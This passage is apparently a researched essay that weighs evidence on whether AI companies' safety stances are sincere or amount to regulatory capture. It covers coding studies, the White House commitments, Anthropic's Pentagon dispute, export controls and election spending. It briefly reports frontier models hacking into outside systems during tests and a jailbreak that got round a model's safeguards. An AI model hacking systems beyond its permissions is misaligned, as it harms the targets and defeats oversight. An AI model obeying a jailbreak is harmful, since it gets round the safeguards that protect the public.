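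Two researchers read each article separately. They chose labels from the list, copied out the passages that supported them, and noted any arguments against regulation that the article reported. One article described a partnership between Mistral and Helsing, a German defence startup, as an attempt by Mistral to build stronger ties with the German government. Only one researcher labelled this "economic coercion of government", which the list defined as using a possible economic gain or loss as a threat to change policy. After discussion, the team narrowed the definition to explicit threats and removed the label from the article.

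That was surely the right decision, since a partnership is not a threat. But whether the same article counted toward the total depended on how the team worded a definition. The article also couldn't show why Mistral wanted closer ties. The company might have wanted military contracts, lighter regulation or both.

Disagreements like this were common. Before discussion, the two coders chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles, overlapped partly on 44, and had no label in common on 35. Discussion corrected some obvious mistakes, and the team discarded labels when one coder still found the evidence too weak. The final labels were therefore chosen more carefully than either coder's first set, but agreement after discussion doesn't show that a different pair would reach the same result.

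The final count was 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. One act can count as more than one instance. In two cases about copyright and privacy, both coders chose "disregard existing laws", and one added "misinterpret laws" because the company had said publicly that it acted lawfully. If both labels stand, publicly denying an accusation raises a company's count from one instance to two.

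How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on who had picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, and officials moving to or from industry jobs appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The forum articles were deliberately chosen to be about capture, so their higher figures are expected. The Reuters figures may be misleading too, because most meetings with officials don't make the news. Advocacy was the second most common channel in the expert interviews, and it almost certainly continued during the three AI summits.

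News coverage also leaves out conduct that would count in a company's favour. Reuters is much more likely to report that a company has attacked a draft law or faces an antitrust complaint than that its engineers spent a week helping government scientists find a dangerous flaw. Articles around the 2025 Paris summit averaged about three mechanisms each, up from two in the earlier periods. Companies may have become more aggressive, or governments may have become more open about wanting less regulation, which would give reporters more to quote.

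The University of Edinburgh's article opens with the claim that AI companies use similar techniques to tobacco, drug and oil companies. Some resemblance was inevitable because the researchers had used those industries to decide which techniques to look for. Hospitals and wind turbine makers also lobby and fund research, as tobacco companies did. To find out whether AI companies resemble tobacco companies more than they resemble other companies, researchers would have to look for the same techniques in news about an industry with a better reputation.

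Using these industries as a model also affects what the list can show about motive. "Private meetings" counts as a mechanism of capture whatever a company says in them, so a coder following the list would record a private warning to officials about a dangerous model in the same way as a request for a tax break. "Ethics washing" means posing as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action, and there is no matching label for a company that does take it. Coders could decide that an article showed no capture, as they did for 11 of the Reuters articles, but any label they applied could only count against a company.

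The arguments the team recorded are more informative. The team found 11 recurring arguments across 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15). None of the 11 is that AI is dangerous. This fits much better with the suspicion that companies want to avoid rules than with the charge that they frighten officials into making them. It isn't decisive, because the coders were looking for arguments that justify capture and had mostly seen industries that deny their products are harmful.

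Birhane and colleagues write that their study is mainly descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and they may be right, but the study's 249 labels don't establish that capture is one.

### Safety methods as an argument against laws

The interviews and news articles contain little about the technical safety work that AI companies publish. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that this work can itself influence regulation by steering officials towards voluntary standards.

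Yew and Judge start from an argument that the legal scholar Tim Wu made in 2003 about file-sharing networks such as Napster. The networks' designers tried to arrange the software so that copyright law would not reach them. Wu distinguished this avoidance from efforts to change the law, which he thought companies made mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge think companies can also use technology to change the law. They compare this to backburning, when firefighters burn a strip of land in advance so that a larger fire has no fuel left.

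Their best example is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that promises safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. The companies present these tests as rigorous. Anthropic describes them as "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI calls its own "science-backed".

When governments consider binding rules, however, the companies emphasise that the tests are immature. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of measuring AI risks was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei gave the same immaturity as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then pay for research to improve the tests, partly through a fund backed by Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The research makes the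 voluntary policies look more scientific, and because it is never finished, a law can always seem premature. Government testers may add to the effect. The UK's institute often doesn't publish its results, so the public may feel reassured that somebody is checking without learning what the testers found.

Yew and Judge identify a real tension, since it is odd for tests to be good enough for deciding when a company should add safeguards but too poor to appear in a law.

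But a safety method can be useful and also convenient for the company that makes it. If a test correctly shows that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the result is still true even if the company gains a reputation for being careful or prefers to run the test voluntarily. Yew and Judge accept this and say they are not arguing that the methods fail to protect people. The research also helps regulators, since a law that requires testing needs tests that work.

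The science may also really be immature, and an honest expert would say so if it were. A bad test can be hard to remove once it is written into law, as OpenAI presumably feared in Europe. But if a test is only in a company's own policy, the company can drop it as soon as it becomes expensive, even if the test is good. Immature science is therefore a decent argument for a flexible law and a much weaker one for having no law. Amodei did not go as far as arguing for no law in his letter, and he also saw benefits in government "pushing AI companies to invest in developing this science".

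A company's actions as the science improves are better evidence of its motive than its argument that the science is immature. If that argument was an excuse, the company should keep saying the science is too young for any law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the year after the letter and later campaigned for stronger state laws, which counts against that reading. But SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, so the endorsement doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted strict testing rules. OpenAI fits Yew and Judge's account better, because in 2025 it asked for a voluntary partnership and protection from state safety laws.

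### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has cautioned against diagnosing regulatory capture whenever a regulator disappoints. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) compare the usual evidence of capture to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered. The argument would give the police reason to question the son, but it wouldn't be enough to convict him.

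Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- Say what the public interest is, in terms that could turn out to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

They require the industry to have "actively and knowingly" pushed policy away from the public interest, so a company that sincerely but mistakenly believed its proposal was good for everyone would not count as capturing a regulator. Wei and colleagues require only that industry's influence led to a policy against the public interest, so a sincere company could count under their definition. Some arguments about whether Anthropic is engaged in regulatory capture may be about which definition to use.

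| Work | Public interest | Change in policy | Industry's intent and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 14 goals, with no ranking | Mostly feared, not observed | Outsiders' views, which conflict |
| Birhane and colleagues | General values such as safety and rights | Not measured | Inferred from press reports; no test of cause |
| Yew and Judge | No explicit test | A few examples | Public requests; little on private aims |

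None of the three works proves capture by this standard, and none was really designed to. The first difficulty is defining the public interest. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed as a guide, so that capture would mean shifting policy away from what Congress intended. That might work for drugs or banks, which have detailed statutes, but it is little help with frontier AI, on which Congress has passed very little legislation.

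An example from Yew and Judge comes closest to the standard. In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that its AI Act did not cover open-source software, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts open-source systems, except for high-risk and certain other uses. Someone alleging capture would still have to show that the exemption harms the public, that lawmakers would not have included it without industry pressure, and that Google knew it was harmful. Many people outside Google also think open-source software deserves an exemption.

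Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who objected to inferring a regulation's intent from who benefited. Every regulation makes somebody better off, he argued, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. Noll was disputing the approach of another economist, George Stigler, who argued in the 1970s that the true purposes of a regulation should be deduced from its effects.

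Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. When it is weak, the regulation still does more good than having none.

They admit that their standard may miss real cases because intent is hard to document, but they think false alarms are currently the bigger problem. Even in their closest American example, the board that once controlled which airlines could enter the market, there is some doubt about how much the industry caused the policy.

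A letter from 1892 is an example of good evidence of motive. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railroads. He wrote that the commission created by the law satisfied the "popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", but that its supervision was almost entirely nominal. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do.

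They are right about the commission, but the letter is excellent evidence of why Olney wanted to keep it. He was writing privately to someone on his own side and had no reason to pretend that he cared about the public. The research on AI companies draws on outsiders' impressions, news stories and documents that the companies wrote for officials to read, and it contains nothing comparable to the letter.

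## Actions that cost a company something

When a company gives up something valuable, the decision can be better evidence of its motive than anything it tells officials. The strength of that evidence depends on what the company gave up, whether it could reverse the decision, and what it gained in reputation, recruitment or sales. It depends most on whether a purely commercial company would have done the same.

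### Pledges that cost little

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 cost the companies very little to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined a year later. They made eight promises:

- Test models for dangerous abilities.
- Share information about risks with governments and each other.
- Protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
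- Reward outsiders who report flaws.
- Label AI-generated audio and images.
- Report publicly on what models can and can't do.
- Study risks to society.
- Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to products companies were already selling. The White House set no penalties and did not arrange for anyone to check compliance.

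In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 narrower promises and looked for public documents showing that each of the 16 companies had kept each one by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company 1 or 0 on each promise. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, Amazon and Meta 20 each, Nvidia 15 and Apple 4.

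A company could score zero without breaking its word, because only one of the eight commitments required it to publish anything. Companies had especially good reason not to disclose security details. Eleven of them scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but with 11 zeros and no perfect scores, the average can't be above 21.) The eight companies that scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws are harder to excuse, since a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports.

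Companies scored highest on promises that required nothing of them or helped them sell. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also advertising. Fourteen got full marks for labelling audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to their models. Those agreements required more of a company, though one that wanted federal contracts might have signed to help win them.

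Even a high score is weak evidence that a company cares about safety. The first seven signers averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the first group's normal business. If so, those companies had largely promised to do what they were already doing.

Six companies made a new pledge on September 29, 2026, at the White House lunch. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which SpaceX now owns, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four things that developers of frontier models should have:

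- Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their makers intend), cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

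The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Zuckerberg said that the auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The public might therefore never learn that a company had broken the accord, so it hardly constrains the companies.

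A company with purely commercial motives had good reasons to sign. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently broken into other organisations' systems during tests, the midterm elections were five weeks away, and the obvious alternative was legislation. Outside auditors and independent board committees are also normal for publicly traded companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public.

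The signers and their allies also wanted different things. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If people who want a slowdown and people who want to avoid regulation can both welcome the accord, signing it reveals little about the signer's motives.

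Around the same time, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Although this looks more expensive than a signature, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could delay without running short of money, and it could end the delay whenever it liked. It also had a reason to wait for bad publicity to pass, since the New York Times reported that day, as Basu notes, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

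### Anthropic's refusal at the Pentagon

Anthropic took a much bigger risk when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the terms allowed uses including offensive cyber operations. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

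On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to give up those two as well. Otherwise, he said, the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military, its partners or any other agency. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on March 3.

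Officials saw the dispute as one about who makes military decisions, and argued that a supplier must not have a veto over them. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for any exception to a limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer,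 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would be odd if he wanted a veto over its operations. The district court also found that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts to Claude, and can't change or switch off a model once the military has it. The department had given the company a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force.

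### What the refusal cost

The $200 million contract was a minor loss for a company of Anthropic's size, but the designation threatened far more of its revenue. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it in fear or confusion. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was asking a judge for protection, and the actual damage was probably smaller because a judge soon blocked part of the ban. MeriTalk reported in April that Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies, and that military contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

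But the loss Anthropic expected when it refused is what matters for judging its motive, and Hegseth had described most of that loss two days earlier. Amodei might have thought Hegseth was bluffing, since Hegseth had threatened in a single meeting to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

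| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law on manipulation by "any person" |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures on March 26 | Declined to suspend the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Set the designation aside on August 27 | Upheld the designation, 2–1, on September 25 |
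| Why the government acted, according to the judges | Mainly to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

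Neither court had to decide why Anthropic refused. The appeals judges wrote that they had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions", but that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They were giving the company the benefit of the doubt, so their remark isn't evidence of its motive.

The courts' disagreement about the government's motive matters for judging Anthropic's, because it affects how much Anthropic lost by refusing. If the appeals court is right, the refusal alone brought on the whole penalty, but if the district court is right, the heavier penalty was for arguing in public, and Anthropic might have lost only the contract by refusing quietly. Arguing in public can also be good for business, and Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations".

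### Would a commercial company have refused?

A purely commercial company could have hoped to gain from the refusal. Some customers prefer a supplier that resists political pressure, and many AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, prefer an employer that does. Employees of OpenAI and Google, the kind of people Anthropic would like to hire, filed a brief on its side in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such a company could also have wanted to avoid the commercial disaster that would follow if a weapon killed the wrong people because Claude made a mistake.

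The decision was also reversible. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, but the two sides were still exchanging drafts on March 4, when Michael wrote that they were "very close".

But Anthropic's competitors could have had the same good publicity and apparently didn't think it was worth a break with the Pentagon. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI's deal reportedly included some safeguards, but it suggests that most commercial companies would have signed.

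Anthropic's public statements can also be compared with a private memo that Amodei sent employees on February 27, which later leaked. He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding its "red lines with integrity", and he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". His private explanation matched his public one, which is evidence of his sincerity. The memo is weaker evidence than Richard Olney's letter about the railroads, because a message to employees is also meant to keep up their morale. Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views, according to WFMD (2026).

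The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic valued the two limits more than the business it expected to lose. It is less clear that safety was the reason. One of the limits mainly protects civil liberties, and Trump and Hegseth blamed left-wing ideology for both. Anthropic had also given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. The two it kept may well have been both the most important for safety and the ones the public was most likely to support, so a company worried about either safety or its reputation could have made the same choice.

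### The June 2026 export controls

A loss the government imposes on a company is not evidence of the company's motive, however large the loss. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

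Officials reportedly acted after Amazon sent them a report on a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. They worried that China might get access to the model, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). Anthropic understood the problem to be a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could help someone find software vulnerabilities. It called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

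Dean Ball says developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release. If so, eighteen days is a long time to lose, about a fifth of a three-month period. Anthropic did not lose those days voluntarily, but according to Brad Smith, it had earlier chosen to refuse when officials asked it to withdraw Fable.

That refusal counts slightly against the concern explanation, because a company frightened of its own models might be expected to withdraw one when officials warned that it could help hackers. But Anthropic's engineers may have studied the jailbreak and sincerely thought it minor. The company also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026). Asking for such a power while subject to a cruder version of it is some evidence of concern, though a company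 that has just lost its best products to an unexplained order also has a commercial reason to want clear procedures.

Some people saw the order as a continuation of the Pentagon dispute, but revenge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials weren't seriously frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. If so, the 18 days were part of the punishment for Anthropic's refusal in February. But two weeks later OpenAI, which had no such feud with officials, limited the release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

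Anthropic's decision in April to limit Mythos to selected partners is better evidence of its motive, because the company gave up sales of its most capable product. A purely commercial company might have done the same, since releasing a powerful hacking tool to everyone exposes the company to lawsuits, and restricting it shows every bank and government how powerful it is. The decision also helped Amodei get back into the White House. The restraint was temporary, since by June customers were using both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

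### Safety promises that companies weakened or missed

If a company gets credit for accepting a loss for safety, it should lose credit for abandoning a safety promise that became expensive. Anthropic abandoned such a promise in February 2026, the same month it refused Hegseth's demand. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time. The February version no longer committed it to stop alone while its competitors carried on. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace.

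The change can't settle the question of motive, because a company moved by strategy would want to escape such a promise, and so would one that sincerely believed the world was safer with Anthropic at the frontier. But the old promise had been some of the best evidence of concern that Anthropic could offer, because keeping it might one day have meant losing its position in the industry. Anthropic could rewrite the policy without penalty, so making the promise risked less than it seemed to.

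In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling superhuman AI over the next four years. It dissolved the team responsible for that research in May 2024. Google had told the White House that it would publish safety reports on significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 several weeks before publishing a report on it. Computing power and early release dates are very valuable to an AI company, so a commercial motive explains these lapses better than it explains a missing web page about insider threats.

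Wang and colleagues also found no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic had given its trust and safety team enough authority or resources. Only Google and Inflection earned that point. The later report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings suggests that the missing evidence may have reflected a real weakness at that company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a commitment that is harder to undo. Its members come from fields such as national security and public policy. WFMD describes how the trust's special shares let it appoint board members and eventually control a majority of the board. Ordinary investors thus gave up some power over the company, which few purely commercial companies would ask them to do. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invested, so the arrangement can't have cost Anthropic much funding, and it probably reassures employees and customers. The trust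 will be much better evidence of Anthropic's motives if its members ever stop the company from doing something profitable.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in gifts to political groups before the midterms. The total includes money from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and personal gifts from people such as Altman, Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the donors disagree with each other about regulation. Three networks account for most of the spending that has drawn attention.

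| Network | Main known donors | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman | Over $140 million raised by April 2026, by its own count | Lighter rules, and one national framework instead of state laws |
| Public First Action and three linked super PACs | Anthropic, which gave $20 million, and others | Over $80 million raised by the end of June, by its own count | AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight |
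| Meta's super PACs | Meta | Reportedly "tens of millions" for one of them | State lawmakers who oppose strict AI laws |

In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) names OpenAI's president, Brockman, as the donor from OpenAI to Leading the Future, though headlines often describe the super PAC as backed by the company. Andreessen and Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave another $25 million in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center lists OpenAI itself among the industry's donors but gives no separate figure for its gifts.

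Leading the Future transferred $10 million to each of two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, in the second quarter (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), so adding up what each group in the network received would count that $20 million twice. The tracker Citation Needed puts the network's super PAC fundraising at $80.8 million, far less than the $140 million the network had announced. The difference may include pledges that donors had not yet paid, and gifts to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

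The $20 million Anthropic gave Public First Action was company money, and about ten times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the second quarter. In February, Anthropic was the only donor the group had disclosed, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). By the end of June, its gift made up no more than a quarter of what the group said it had raised (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so calling the whole network Anthropic's would be an exaggeration. Stan adds that Anthropic restricted its gift to policy education. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for education and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

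Meta's spending is the easiest to attribute to a company. Its founder could have joined Leading the Future, but Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center suggests in The Verge's *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* that a company keeps control by funding a super PAC alone and would lose it by adding partners. The only amount reported for Meta's plans is the "tens of millions" that Winsome Marketing, citing Axios, says the company was putting into its second state-focused super PAC. By March 6, 2026, Meta's groups had spent only $1.6 million on races, compared with $3 million by Public First's network and $11.3 million by Leading the Future's, according to the tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026).

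### What a large gift reveals

A large gift, like an expensive lobbying campaign, shows how much the donor cares about the outcome but not why. Suppose a company expects a bill to cost it $5 billion. A $20 million gift that makes the bill one percentage point less likely to pass saves the company $50 million on average, so it is a good investment even if the company cares only about profit. A donor who thinks the bill would prevent $5 billion worth of harm to the public has just as good a reason to spend $20 million making it one point more likely to pass, and neither donor can take the money back.

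The policies a donor supports are better evidence of its motives than the amount it gives. Leading the Future wants lighter regulation, which would benefit most people who have invested heavily in AI. The strategy explanation predicts donations to it, though the donors may also sincerely believe that strict rules would hurt the country. Anthropic paid to support rules that would apply to its own models, so it wasn't simply trying to avoid regulation, unless it hoped to prevent stricter rules. But Sacks would also expect this from a company trying to burden its rivals. To distinguish concern about safety from an attempt to burden rivals, we would need to know whether Public First Action backs rules that would hurt Anthropic as much as its competitors.

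Personal gifts are in one respect stronger evidence about the giver than company money is, because executives can't pass the cost on to shareholders. But Brockman presumably owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a policy that made the company more valuable could earn him many times what he gave. His gift also doesn't show what the rest of OpenAI's leadership wanted. Anthropic's gift is better evidence about Anthropic as an organisation, because its leaders chose to spend the company's money this way.

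It is unclear exactly what the money bought. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, the Campaign Legal Center alleges that Think Big and American Mission hid the final recipients of more than 90 percent of their spending by sending it through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (*AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, Birnbaum, 2026).
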